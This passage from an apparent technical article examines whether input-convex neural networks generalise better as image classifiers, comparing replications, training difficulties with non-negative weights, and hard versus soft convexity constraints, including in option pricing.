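A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Sivaprasad and colleagues found that convexity improved calibration in all three architectures, most noticeably in the MLP and AllConv. They show this only in diagrams, without giving numerical calibration errors, and don't compare convexity with other methods of improving calibration.

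Overconfidence can also explain how AllConv can overfit in terms of test loss and still be more accurate than the convex version. On correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary AllConv's test loss began to rise after a few passes through the data, while the convex version's test loss followed its training loss. The loss for each image is −ln q, where q is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If q falls from 10% to 0.1% on an image the network already gets wrong, the loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9, but accuracy doesn't change. The convex network may therefore give more reliable probabilities even though it makes more mistakes.

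### Combining several convex networks

The convex networks misclassify many training images, so Sivaprasad and colleagues also tested the sequential mixture of experts described above, with three convex networks as the experts and a small ordinary network as the gate. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Architecture | One ordinary network | One convex network | Three convex networks with a gate | Three convex networks with an oracle |
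|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 63.83 | 69.89 | 71.80 | 85.47 |
| AllConv | 92.80 | 90.60 | 92.83 | 96.30 |
| DenseNet | 94.06 | 91.12 | 93.25 | 97.19 |

Combining three convex networks with a gate brought AllConv level with a single ordinary network, but DenseNet remained 0.8 points behind. The generalisation gap widened but stayed smaller than that of the ordinary networks. The combination requires more computation than one network, and the table doesn't include a combination of three ordinary networks for comparison.

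The oracle is a hypothetical gate that always picks a network with the right answer if there is one. Its accuracy shows that the three networks make different mistakes, but it needs the correct label, so it can't be used on new images. Simply having three attempts also raises its accuracy. Three independent random guesses among ten classes would include the right answer 27% of the time.

A separate experiment combined networks that each had a single convex output to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. An ordinary MLP reached 89.63% test accuracy, with a generalisation gap of about 10 points. A single convex network had almost no gap but was less accurate. Adding more convex networks brought accuracy closer to the ordinary MLP's, while combining several ordinary MLPs did not improve on one.

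### Replications and larger tests

In the closest thing to an independent replication, Hoedt and Klambauer also trained fully connected convex networks as image classifiers, but write that they "do not observe the same generalisation benefits". They searched for the best settings for each type of network, including depth, width and learning rate, and trained for up to 25 passes through the data.

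| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.62 | 55.92 |
| Convex, standard starting weights | 98.28 | 54.74 |
| Convex, with skip connections | 98.30 | 52.47 |
| Convex, improved starting weights | 98.27 | 55.64 |

The best convex network was 0.3 points less accurate than the ordinary one on each dataset, whereas Sivaprasad and colleagues found a 6-point gain on CIFAR-10. This wasn't an exact replication, because the convex networks used ReLU instead of ELU and set negative weights to zero. The ordinary network was also 8 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than theirs. It may have had less time to overfit, in which case convexity would have had less overfitting to reduce.

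The search could include or omit a penalty on large weights. On both datasets, the best ordinary networks used the penalty, while the best convex networks with improved starting weights did not. This weakly suggests that convexity is self-regularising and may partly replace the penalty. In these tests, though, the ordinary network with the penalty was still slightly more accurate.

*Input Invex Neural Network* (2021) studies invex functions and includes convex networks for comparison. Invex functions are a broader class than convex ones, and every stationary point of an invex function is a global minimum. Here too, the convex network was less accurate than the ordinary one on all ten image classes, averaging 96.9% against 99.1%. On three classes it was also less accurate than logistic regression, a linear classifier. Linear functions are convex, so this again suggests a problem with training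 and not just a limit on what the network can represent.

No independent group appears to have repeated the IOC-NN experiments with the original design, and no one has replicated the convolutional results. Hoedt and Klambauer wrote in 2023 that proficient results with convex convolutional networks were "still to be made". As of late 2026, there appear to be no published tests of convex classifiers with transformers or on ImageNet, the standard collection of more than a million training photographs.

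Non-negative weights would not be enough to make a transformer convex, because its attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Such a product need not be convex, as the earlier example of x₁x₂ showed.

Research on convex networks has mostly turned to problems where convexity is useful for reasons other than generalisation. *A lift for input-convex neural net training* (Siahkoohi, 2026) lists uses in modelling probability distributions, optimal transport and image reconstruction, but not image classification.

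## Does the smaller gap come from the restriction or from harder training?

The convex networks in the experiments of Sivaprasad and colleagues had smaller generalisation gaps than ordinary networks, but they also had lower training accuracy. Convexity may remove the functions that overfit from the hypothesis class, so that no training method could find them. Alternatively, the class may still contain these functions, but non-negative weights make the network so hard to train that training ends before reaching them. If training difficulty is the reason, a better training method could bring the overfitting back, and stopping an ordinary network's training early might give the same benefit with less computation.

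The restriction can explain the smaller gap only if the networks are limited in size. As shown above, every overfitted ReLU classifier has a convex equivalent that makes the same predictions, but the equivalent may need many more units. In a network of fixed size, convexity could rule out most of the functions that memorise the training data. This would explain why the convex AllConv did not fit random labels even with long training.

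The best evidence for the training explanation is that convex networks often do worse than functions they can represent. For example, the convex MLP scored 10% on random labels, although some linear classifiers would score about 28%. The rule that Sivaprasad and colleagues use to keep weights non-negative may prevent a close fit. It resets a weight just below zero to about e⁻⁵, or 0.0067. In the MLP experiments, each update initially moved a weight by roughly 0.0001. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight down, the weight takes about 67 updates to fall from 0.0067 to zero, then jumps back up and starts again. These repeated jumps could stop a network from memorising individual images whether or not its output is convex.

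### Three convex networks with different gaps

Sivaprasad and colleagues compared three kinds of convex MLP on CIFAR-10, each with three hidden layers of 800 units. The table gives their accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.17 | 63.83 | 35.34 |
| Convex, ReLU | 46.81 | 27.36 | 19.45 |
| Convex, ReLU with skip connections | 62.80 | 53.07 | 9.73 |
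| IOC-NN | 73.27 | 69.89 | 3.38 |

The last three networks are all convex, yet their gaps range from 3 to 19 points, so convexity alone doesn't determine the gap. Capacity doesn't explain the order either. The network with skip connections can represent everything that the plain convex ReLU network can, by setting the skip weights to zero. It also has about twice as many parameters, yet its gap is half as large.

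Among the convex networks, the one with the lowest training accuracy had the widest gap. This contradicts a simple version of the training explanation, in which a worse fit to the training data always means a narrower gap.

The plain convex network's low accuracy is probably due to poor training. Hoedt and Klambauer reached 54.7% on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of network, using one hidden layer of 1,000 units and standard starting weights. A network with three hidden layers can reproduce any network with one hidden layer of the same width, because the extra layers can copy the first layer's outputs. Copying requires only weights of 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves the outputs unchanged because they are never negative. The plain network was slightly narrower, at 800 units per layer, but it could probably still represent functions about twice as accurate as the one training found.

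### Removing the constraint on batch normalisation

Batch normalisation standardises each unit's values over the current batch of examples, then multiplies them by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant. A negative γ can break convexity, but Sivaprasad and colleagues' networks kept their desirable properties even without constraining γ.

Allowing γ to be negative removes most of the restriction on the hypothesis class. Suppose the first layer computes max{0, x} and max{0, −x}, which add up to |x|. With a negative γ, a unit in the next layer can compute max{0, 1 − |x|}, a tent-shaped bump. With more inputs, the same construction puts a small bump around any chosen point. A large enough network could put a bump around every training image and so fit any set of labels.

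If the gap stayed narrow in networks with many negative values of γ, convexity could not be the cause. But γ usually starts at 1 and may have stayed positive in every unit, in which case the networks were still convex and the result doesn't help to separate the two explanations. Sivaprasad and colleagues don't report how many values became negative or any accuracies for this version.

### Cats and dogs

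Pfrommer and colleagues trained single-output convex networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Without the extra absolute-value features described above, the network reached 73.4% training accuracy and 57.3% test accuracy. When the two classes swapped roles, training accuracy was 77.2% and test accuracy was 63.9%.

These networks fitted the training images badly and still had gaps of 16 and 13 points. Pfrommer and colleagues kept the batch-normalisation scales positive, so the networks were convex by construction. Convexity therefore doesn't guarantee a narrow gap. The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because the test figures come from 1,000 images and use a threshold that makes the network equally accurate on both classes. The training figures may not use that threshold.

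The perfect classifier described above has 15 million parameters. Pfrommer and colleagues' network had five convolutional layers with 16 channels each, or at most about 31,000 weights, and was perhaps too small to fit the training images perfectly. They also trained their models with a penalty on steep slopes, which can lower training accuracy. The 73.4% could therefore reflect the network's size, the penalty or poor optimisation.

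As of late 2026, there appears to be no published solution to their open problem of reaching 100% training accuracy on these images with a convex ReLU network. However, their own test of whether the classes are separable nearly provides one, if the network doesn't have to come from ordinary training. For each dog x, the test finds the closest point p in the convex hull of the cats. Now take the unit

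max{0, (x − p)·(z − p)},

where z is the input. When z is the dog x, the unit equals the squared distance from x to p, which is positive. For every cat it is zero, because otherwise moving from p towards that cat would lead to a point in the hull that is closer to x. Adding up these units gives the perfect classifier described above. The unsolved part is getting ordinary training to find such a network.

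### Why non-negative weights distort signals

The starting weights of an ordinary network are centred on zero, so positive and negative contributions to each unit roughly cancel and the sum that enters the unit is about zero on average. Non-negative weights can't cancel in this way. Hoedt and Klambauer show that the average sum entering a unit is

N × (average weight) × (average output of the previous layer) + (average bias),

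where N is the number of units in the previous layer.

In a network with layers of 800 ReLU units, the usual starting weights have a standard deviation of √(2/800) = 0.05, and taking their absolute values gives an average weight of about 0.04. If the sums entering the first layer have mean 0 and variance 1, that layer's outputs average about 0.4. The average sum entering the second layer is then 800 × 0.04 × 0.4, or about 13, and the average sum entering the third is about 400.

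The units also become too similar. Even if the first layer's outputs are uncorrelated, the summed inputs to any two second-layer units have a correlation of about 0.64, because both sums add the same values with positive weights. In the third layer the correlation is above 0.99, so all 800 units carry almost the same signal. Batch normalisation corrects the averages but not this similarity, because shifting two quantities and rescaling them by positive factors doesn't change their correlation.

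Hoedt and Klambauer choose starting weights that keep the correlation at about ½. For 800 units, their formulas give an average weight of 0.0023 with a standard deviation of 0.035. They draw the weights from a very skewed distribution, so more than half are below 0.0002 and a few are much larger. Each unit therefore depends mainly on a few units in the previous layer, which differ from unit to unit. Starting biases of about −0.74 cancel the remaining average.

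The correction to the correlation was essential. When Hoedt and Klambauer changed only the biases, the networks learned faster at first but got stuck at the same training loss as before. Even the full method doesn't remove the problem in very deep networks, because any deviation from a correlation of ½ grows by about 15% per layer.

### Results with better starting weights

Hoedt and Klambauer tested the method on networks with five hidden layers, training each type ten times for ten passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, convex networks with standard starting weights levelled off at a higher training loss than ordinary networks. With the new starting weights, they learned about as well as the ordinary ones. Starting weights don't change the hypothesis class, so convexity did not cause the higher loss.

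In the separate accuracy test on CIFAR-10 described above, the new weights raised the convex network's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The best convex networks in that test had a single hidden layer, so little distortion could build up. The improvement was larger on a drug-discovery task, predicting twelve kinds of toxicity from a molecule's structure. There, the new weights raised the average area under the ROC curve from 78.3% to 80.6%. This area is the probability that a model ranks a random toxic molecule above a random harmless one.

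In both tests, making training easier improved the results on new data, so the difficulty of training was not useful regularisation there. But these tests don't show whether better training would remove the advantage that Sivaprasad and colleagues found. Hoedt and Klambauer's convex networks had no such advantage to remove, since they were no more accurate than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 even with standard starting weights.

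An engineering paper, *Regional Frequency-Constrained Planning for the Optimal Sizing of Power Systems* (2025), attributes the poor convergence of convex networks to bad starting weights and uses the same remedy.

### Weights that get stuck near zero

Even with good starting weights, weights near zero can cause problems later in training. Siahkoohi studies these problems under two common methods. With clipping, random differences between batches keep pushing weights away from zero and back again, so the set of zero weights never settles. The other method stores an unrestricted number v and uses the softplus ln(1 + eᵛ) as the weight. When the weight is 0.05, the gradient with respect to v is only about a twentieth of the gradient with respect to the weight, and the ratio shrinks further for smaller weights. In the example above, the average weight in a layer of 800 units was already 0.04,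 so many weights in a wide network can get stuck.

Siahkoohi's alternative, the lift, uses a second network to compute part of v from the current batch. This makes v vary between batches, which can help a weight move away from near zero. After training, the weights are fixed and the second network is no longer needed, so the final model has the same architecture as with softplus.

On four one-dimensional probability distributions, the lift came closer to the target than softplus in all 120 paired runs. On three larger datasets with 6 to 43 variables, it had lower training and held-out loss than both softplus and clipping in every valid run. When almost no weights came near zero, the methods performed about equally well. These results again suggest that convex networks often underfit because of how they are trained, and that fitting the training data better need not make them generalise worse.

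Siahkoohi also reports that the lift reached a higher median accuracy than Sivaprasad and colleagues' weight rule on their classification task. So that rule probably doesn't reach the highest accuracy a convex network can achieve.

The best starting weights can depend on how training keeps the weights non-negative. On an image-reconstruction task, a softplus network with Hoedt and Klambauer's starting weights did not train at all within the usual number of steps, while networks that used clipping trained every time.

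Convex networks can be slow to train even with a single input. The slope of a convex function of one variable never decreases, so an increasing network can be used to learn the slope instead of a convex network to learn the function. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) compares the two from ten random starts each. The increasing network reached a lower training error in about half the time.

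### Networks with similar training accuracy

If convexity only makes a network fit the training data less closely, an ordinary network stopped at the same training accuracy should do as well on new data as a convex one. Sivaprasad and colleagues' experiment with random labels comes close to testing this. The table gives the accuracies of both versions of AllConv at the point where test accuracy was highest.

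| Random labels | Training, ordinary | Training, convex | Test, ordinary | Test, convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72.80 | 69.92 | 85.72 | 85.85 |
| 40% | 56.48 | 55.01 | 80.47 | 81.58 |
| 60% | 38.52 | 37.90 | 75.80 | 75.91 |
| 80% | 22.40 | 21.93 | 60.24 | 61.48 |

The two versions had similar training accuracy at these points, and their test accuracies differed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Convexity seems to act much like early stopping here, except that the convex network changes far less if training continues.

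The MLP results on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images are harder to explain this way. The ordinary MLP ended with 98% training accuracy and 64% test accuracy, while the convex MLP had 73% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy. Sivaprasad and colleagues used validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, so if the ordinary MLP had done better on new images when its training accuracy was 73%, early stopping should have picked that point. If early stopping worked as intended, the convex MLP's looser fit to the training data can't explain its whole 6-point advantage on the test set. Convexity might explain the rest, but so might the other differences between the two networks.

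### Experiments that could settle the question

One test would be to train both networks with the same inputs, activation function and learning-rate schedule, and record test accuracy at every level of training accuracy. If the two curves coincided, the smaller gap would come entirely from fitting the training data less closely. If the convex network had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, it would be learning functions that generalise better, not just fitting less closely.

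Another test would keep the weights non-negative but remove convexity. It would replace ELU in half of the units with its mirror image, c(u) = −ELU(−u), which also increases everywhere but is concave. The network could then represent humps, such as c(x) + c(−x), which is 0 at x = 0 and about −1.1 at x = ±2. The weights would start from the same values and follow the same update rule as before. If the gap stayed just as narrow, convexity could not be the cause.

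The reverse test, convexity without non-negative weights, is harder to run. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that with one hidden layer and one output, requiring non-negative weights excludes no convex function that the architecture could otherwise represent. With two hidden layers it does. Their example uses h₁ = max{0, x₁} and h₂ = max{0, x₂}:

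f = max{0, h₂ − h₁ − 1} + max{0, 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.5}.

The function f is convex even though the weight on h₁ in its first term is negative. Whenever the first term is positive, h₂ is greater than 1, so the second term is also positive and the two add up to h₁ + 2h₂ − 1.5. Therefore f is the largest of 0, 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 and h₁ + 2h₂ − 1.5, which are all convex. No convex network with non-negative weights and the same layer sizes can represent f. Gagneux and colleagues also give an exact test of whether a ReLU network is convex, but it is practical only for small networks. Researchers could use this test to find small convex networks with negative weights and compare their gaps with those of standard convex networks.

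Finally, one could keep the hypothesis class fixed and change only the training method. Sivaprasad and colleagues tried alternatives to exponentiation but don't report the training accuracy or gap for each. Those figures would have helped, since all the alternatives produce networks with non-negative weights. Hoedt and Klambauer's starting weights and Siahkoohi's lift could also be tried. If better training raised the convex MLP's training accuracy from 73% towards 98% and the gap widened with it, the narrow gap would have come from poor training. If several good methods all stopped near 73%, the restriction would be the more likely cause. Making the layers wider would then show whether the limit depends on the network's size.

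## Is a hard restriction better than a flexible model with a soft preference?

The classical argument for convex networks is that a model that can fit noise is likely to generalise badly. But *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) found that ordinary networks can fit pure noise and still do well on real data. Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and with random ones. The table gives accuracies, in per cent, for networks trained without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights. All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the correct labels.

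| Network | Parameters | Test, correct labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.00 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.00 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Inception and the larger MLP have about the same number of parameters, and both can memorise random labels perfectly. Yet Inception is 33 points more accurate on new images. Its convolutions must therefore help it generalise without preventing memorisation.

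AlexNet gives a more direct comparison with convex networks. When Zhang and colleagues penalised large weights, AlexNet could no longer fit the random labels, much like the convex AllConv. On the correct labels, the penalty raised its test accuracy by only 1.3 points, from 76.07% to 77.36%. A network's failure to memorise noise is therefore a poor guide to how well it will classify real images.

### Why the size of the class can't explain this

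Inception's generalisation gap was 14 points with correct labels and 90 points with random ones. The hypothesis class, the images and the training settings were the same in both cases. VC dimension depends only on the class, and Rademacher complexity only on the class and the images, so neither changes with the labels. A bound based on either must therefore be at least 90 points, so it can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with correct labels.

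Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the same training method also found functions that fit the random labels, so the set of functions it can reach must be very large too. This counts against the argument that training reaches only a small part of the class.

None of this contradicts the classical theorems, which guarantee a narrow gap for a small class but don't imply a wide one for a large class. Some newer bounds are tighter because they measure only the part of the class near the starting weights. Lei and Xie multiply the distance each hidden unit's input weights have moved by the size of its output weights, then sum over the units. For networks with one hidden layer, they report error bounds below 100% even with far more parameters than training examples.

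Sterkenburg and colleagues also explain why a wide gap between training and test error can be harmless. Suppose 10% of labels are unpredictable noise, so that even the best possible classifier has a test error of 10%. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero, so its gap is 10 points even if its test error is the lowest possible. Narrowing this gap would not necessarily improve its predictions.

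### Double descent

The trade-off between approximation and estimation error suggests that test error should first fall and then rise as a model grows. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to double descent, in which test error can fall again as the model grows beyond the size needed to fit the training data perfectly. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces this pattern back to at least 1989 and reproduces it with a linear model.

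Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n training examples and d features, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. When d is larger than n, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. Noise in the labels then adds to the expected squared test error by

d/(n − d − 1) times the noise variance if d < n − 1, and

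n/(d − n − 1) times the noise variance if d > n + 1.

The table gives this multiple for 100 training examples.

| Features | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

When the number of features is close to the number of examples, the model has very few ways to fit the noise, and they require very large weights. With 1,000 features, it can spread the noise over many small weights, which hardly affect predictions on new data.

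The real pattern gets spread out too. If all the features are equally important, the solution with 1,000 features keeps on average only 10% of the squared length of the true weight vector. A very large model therefore predicts well only if its preference for small weights suits the data, for example when a few high-variance features account for most of the pattern.

Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a similar analysis by Bartlett and colleagues, in which the fitted function is the sum of a simple part and a spiky part. The simple part predicts well, while the spikes fit the noisy training points and rarely affect predictions at new points.

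### A preference for simple functions

Wilson argues that ruling functions out is unnecessary and usually undesirable. His alternative is a soft inductive bias, which combines a very flexible hypothesis class with a preference for the simpler functions among those that fit the data. Such a model can fit noise when the data contain nothing else, but will fit a simple function if one works.

A variant of the finite-class bound makes this precise. Before seeing the data, give each function h a positive weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class then satisfies

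true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The proof is almost the same as before, except that it divides the allowed probability of failure, δ, in proportion to the weights instead of equally. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.07 for a function with weight 2⁻¹⁰ and 0.19 for one with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however many other functions the class contains.

Restricting the class to convex functions amounts to giving every other function a weight of zero. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ convex functions with equal weights. If we give half the total weight to non-convex functions instead, the bound for each convex function rises only from 0.190 to 0.191, and the model can use a non-convex function if no convex one fits well.

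A real network that compresses to C bits can be given a weight of about 2⁻ᶜ. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that guarantees, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 images. The formula above would give this guarantee only for a network that makes no training errors and compresses to at most about 500 bytes, though sharper versions are less restrictive.

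Nobody has to design the preference for simple functions. Wilson argues that larger networks have a stronger preference because simple solutions take up a larger share of the weight settings that fit the data. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until some fitted the training data. These networks generalised about as well as trained ones, which suggests that the preference doesn't come only from the training method.

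### How a penalty differs from a restriction

Wilson's main example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty γʲwⱼ² on the coefficient of xʲ, where γ is greater than 1. The penalty grows with j, so the model uses high powers only if they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. He compared an order-2 polynomial, an order-15 polynomial and a penalised order-15 polynomial on three problems of varying complexity. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others at every training set size.

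A smaller example allows an exact comparison that includes convexity. Let f(x) = w₁x + w₂x², with half of the n training inputs at −1, half at 1, and noise of variance 1 in the labels. Least squares estimates w₂ as the average label. There are three ways to limit w₂:

- A penalty of 10w₂², added to the sum of squared errors, multiplies the estimate by n/(n + 10).
- Requiring f to be convex means requiring w₂ ≥ 0, which replaces negative estimates with zero.
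- Deleting the x² term sets w₂ to zero whatever the data.

The table gives the expected squared error of the estimate.

| True w₂ | Examples | No limit | Penalty | Convex | Term deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.250 |
| −0.5 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.260 | 0.250 |
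| −0.5 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The penalty helps with 10 examples and makes almost no difference with 1,000, because the data then outweigh it. It never does much harm here, even when the true function is concave. The convexity constraint does serious harm in that case, and more data doesn't help.

When the true function is a straight line, however, the convexity constraint halves the error at both sample sizes, because it rules out all negative estimates of w₂. Deleting the term reduces the error further. A correct restriction can therefore keep its relative advantage as data accumulate, while a penalty loses its advantage. When the true function is clearly convex, with w₂ = 0.5, the constraint helps little even with 10 examples, because the estimate is rarely negative without it.

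### What a soft preference leaves unexplained

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations like Wilson's depend on an assumption about the data. The classical theorems guarantee a small gap between training and test error for any small class, whatever the true function is, but no comparable theorem shows that a simple function is more likely to be accurate than a complicated one. Wilson's bound holds for any choice of weights, but it guarantees a low error only if a function with a high weight fits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that a function can be simple in one mathematical language and complicated in another.

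This objection is fair, but a hard restriction needs a similar assumption if the aim is high test accuracy and not just a small generalisation gap. The main difference is that the hard restriction's guarantee about the gap is available before training, while Wilson's bound depends on which function training finds.

A hard constraint also has the advantage of holding everywhere, whereas training with a penalty usually checks convexity only at a finite set of points. Suppose the penalty checks whether the second derivative is non-negative at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. A function with second derivative cos(20πx) passes every check, since the cosine equals 1 at those points, but it curves downward halfway between them.

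### Hard and soft constraints on option prices

*Deep Local Volatility* (Chataigner, Crépey and Dixon, 2020) compared hard and soft constraints on the prices of put options, which give the right to sell an asset at the strike price. The option price must be convex in the strike price and, after a standard adjustment for interest and dividends, must not fall as the time to expiry increases. The paper used August 2001 prices of options on the German DAX index, which then stood at about 5,600.

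The hard-constrained network had non-negative weights and a sparse first layer, which processed the strike price and the time to expiry separately. The soft-constrained networks could have weights of either sign but were penalised for violating either condition at a training point. The table gives the root mean squared pricing errors and the number of points where the prices violated the conditions.

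| | Hard, sparse | Soft, sparse | Soft, dense | No constraints, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 28.13 | 6.87 | 2.28 | 2.56 |
| Test error | 28.91 | 4.09 | 3.53 | 3.77 |
| Violations, training | 0 | 1 of 254 | 0 | 63 of 254 |
| Violations, test | 0 | 2 of 360 | 0 | 44 of 360 |

The dense network with soft constraints had the lowest test error and no violations at the points tested. The hard-constrained network's test error was eight times as high. Its training error was almost as high as its test error, so its generalisation gap was narrow, but it fitted the prices badly. Sparsity can't be the main reason for the poor fit, because the sparse network with soft constraints did far better.

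In a preprint of the study, Dixon, Crépey and Chataigner suggest that hard constraints reduce what the network can represent. But the network imposes more than the two intended conditions. Because all its weights are non-negative and its later activations are convex, the amount that extra time adds to the option's price can never shrink as the strike price rises. For real put options, this amount is largest when the strike price is near the asset's current price and falls as the strike moves away in either direction. The hard-constrained network therefore can't represent realistic prices, even though they are convex in the strike price. This extra condition probably causes much of the error, so the comparison doesn't show that convexity itself makes the network less accurate.

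Accurate prices also didn't ensure accurate derivatives of the price. Chataigner and colleagues used each network to calculate local volatility, which describes how strongly the asset's price fluctuates at a given price and date. The formula divides by the second derivative of the option price, so small errors in that derivative can have large effects. When they simulated the asset with these volatilities and priced the options again, the average error over three days was about 60 for the soft-constrained network and 58 for the hard-constrained one. A further penalty that kept local volatility within set limits reduced the soft-constrained network's error to about 9 but hardly changed the hard-constrained network's error.

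The preprint still calls hard constraints "the only fail-safe approach" to preventing violations, because the penalties act only at the training points.

### Penalties, slack variables and convex networks

Another weakness of an ordinary penalty is that it falls to zero once the network satisfies the constraint. It then no longer affects training, so later updates can break the constraint again. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, saw networks alternate between satisfying and violating constraints in this way.

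Their remedy is to train a second network, whose outputs are always positive, alongside the main one. Training pulls the main network's curvature towards those outputs. The curvature and the outputs never match exactly, so the pull continues even when the main network satisfies the constraint. This is still a soft constraint because the main network can violate it.

Wiedemann and colleagues tested the method on convex functions with two to five inputs, using 1,000 training examples with noise of standard deviation 0.05. They penalised violations of convexity at 10,000 new points in each training step, then checked for violations at 10 million points after training. The table gives the mean absolute error on the noisy training data and the percentage of points with downward curvature in some direction. The convex network had no violations.

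| Inputs | Error, no constraint | Error, penalty | Error, slack | Error, convex network | Violations, no constraint | Violations, penalty | Violations, slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.054 | 38% | 0.033% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.065 | 80% | 0.13% | 0.00003% |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.078 | 92% | 0.29% | 0.0018% |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.110 | 96% | 0.60% | 0.0099% |

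With three or more inputs, the unconstrained network violated convexity at most of the points, even though the true function was convex and the network fitted the data well. The true functions are almost flat in some directions over large regions, so even a tiny wiggle in the network's output there counts as a violation.

These training errors show that the convex network fitted poorly, but not which method would predict new values best. The noise has an average size of about 0.040, so even the true function would have about that much error on these data. With five inputs, the convex network's error was 0.110, so on average it must have been at least 0.07 away from the true function at the training points. A large enough convex network can approximate these functions, so the poor fit is probably due to the network's size or its training. Wiedemann and colleagues point to the slow training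 of convex networks.

A network with a hard constraint doesn't always fit the training data worse. In a test with one input, where the function had to be increasing, a network that was increasing by construction had a training error of 0.085. The slack method had an error of 0.096 with a main network of similar size and 0.071 with a more flexible one. All three satisfied the constraint in every run, whereas a network trained with the ordinary penalty did so in only 2 of 100 runs.

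Soft constraints become harder to enforce as the number of inputs grows. With two inputs, the 10,000 points correspond to a grid with 100 points along each axis, but with five inputs, the grid has only about six points per axis. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, no feasible number of points could cover the space, and the matrix of second derivatives at a single point has about 9.4 million entries. Non-negative weights guarantee convexity for any number of inputs without these checks. Wiedemann and colleagues recommend building constraints into the network where a suitable architecture exists.

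For many constraints, no network architecture guarantees that the constraint holds. Wiedemann and colleagues' main application was a model of 251 daily sets of Nasdaq-100 option prices, where the no-arbitrage conditions are more complicated than convexity. The slack method had no measured violations and a mean error of 0.0069. An ordinary penalty left violations at 0.03% to 0.06% of points and had an error of 0.010.

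### Correcting a model after training

One can also train a model without the convexity constraint and then change its predictions as little as possible to make them convex. If the true function is convex, this reduces the total squared error at the adjusted points by at least the squared size of the change. This is because an average of two convex functions is convex, so the convex functions form a convex set, and moving to the nearest point of a convex set brings one closer to every point in it.

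For example, suppose a model predicts 0, 1 and 0 at x = 0, 1 and 2, while the true values are all 0. The nearest convex predictions are ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. The total squared error falls from 1 to ⅓, a drop of ⅔, which equals the sum of the squared changes to the predictions. If the original predictions are almost convex, the correction is small, and so is the guaranteed gain.

*Prediction Rule Reshaping* (Bonakdarpour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) presents methods of this kind for both convex and monotone constraints, but tests only the monotone ones. The methods adjust random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Accuracy hardly changed on the four tasks tested. For instance, the error in predicted house prices was 2.594% before the correction and 2.588% or 2.594% after it, depending on the method. Accuracy at detecting spam was 95.4% before and 95.3% or 95.4% after.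 The constraints made the predictions more consistent with prior knowledge, but they were not useful as regularisation.

### The parallel with symmetry

Researchers have studied the choice between hard and soft constraints more thoroughly for symmetry than for convexity. A network f is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in some group, such as rotations. For example, if a network predicts how objects will move, rotating the whole scene should rotate the prediction.

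A correct symmetry reduces the data needed because each example also provides information about its transformed versions. For example, a model that predicts the strength of the force between two rigid objects needs 12 inputs, six for each object's position and orientation. But the force doesn't change if we move or rotate the pair together, so it depends on only six numbers. With 10,000 examples, this lowers the rate for Lipschitz functions given earlier from 0.27 to 0.10. Convexity in all 12 inputs would also lower it to 0.10.

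Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested whether this advantage persists with more data and computing power. They trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict the motion of colliding rigid objects. The laws of physics make the symmetry exact if the direction of gravity rotates with the scene.

In one set of experiments, the amount of computation was fixed while the amount of distinct training data increased by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant network needed less data than the ordinary one. But data augmentation, which applies random rotations, reflections and shifts to the training examples, largely closed this gap when the ordinary network made enough passes over the data.

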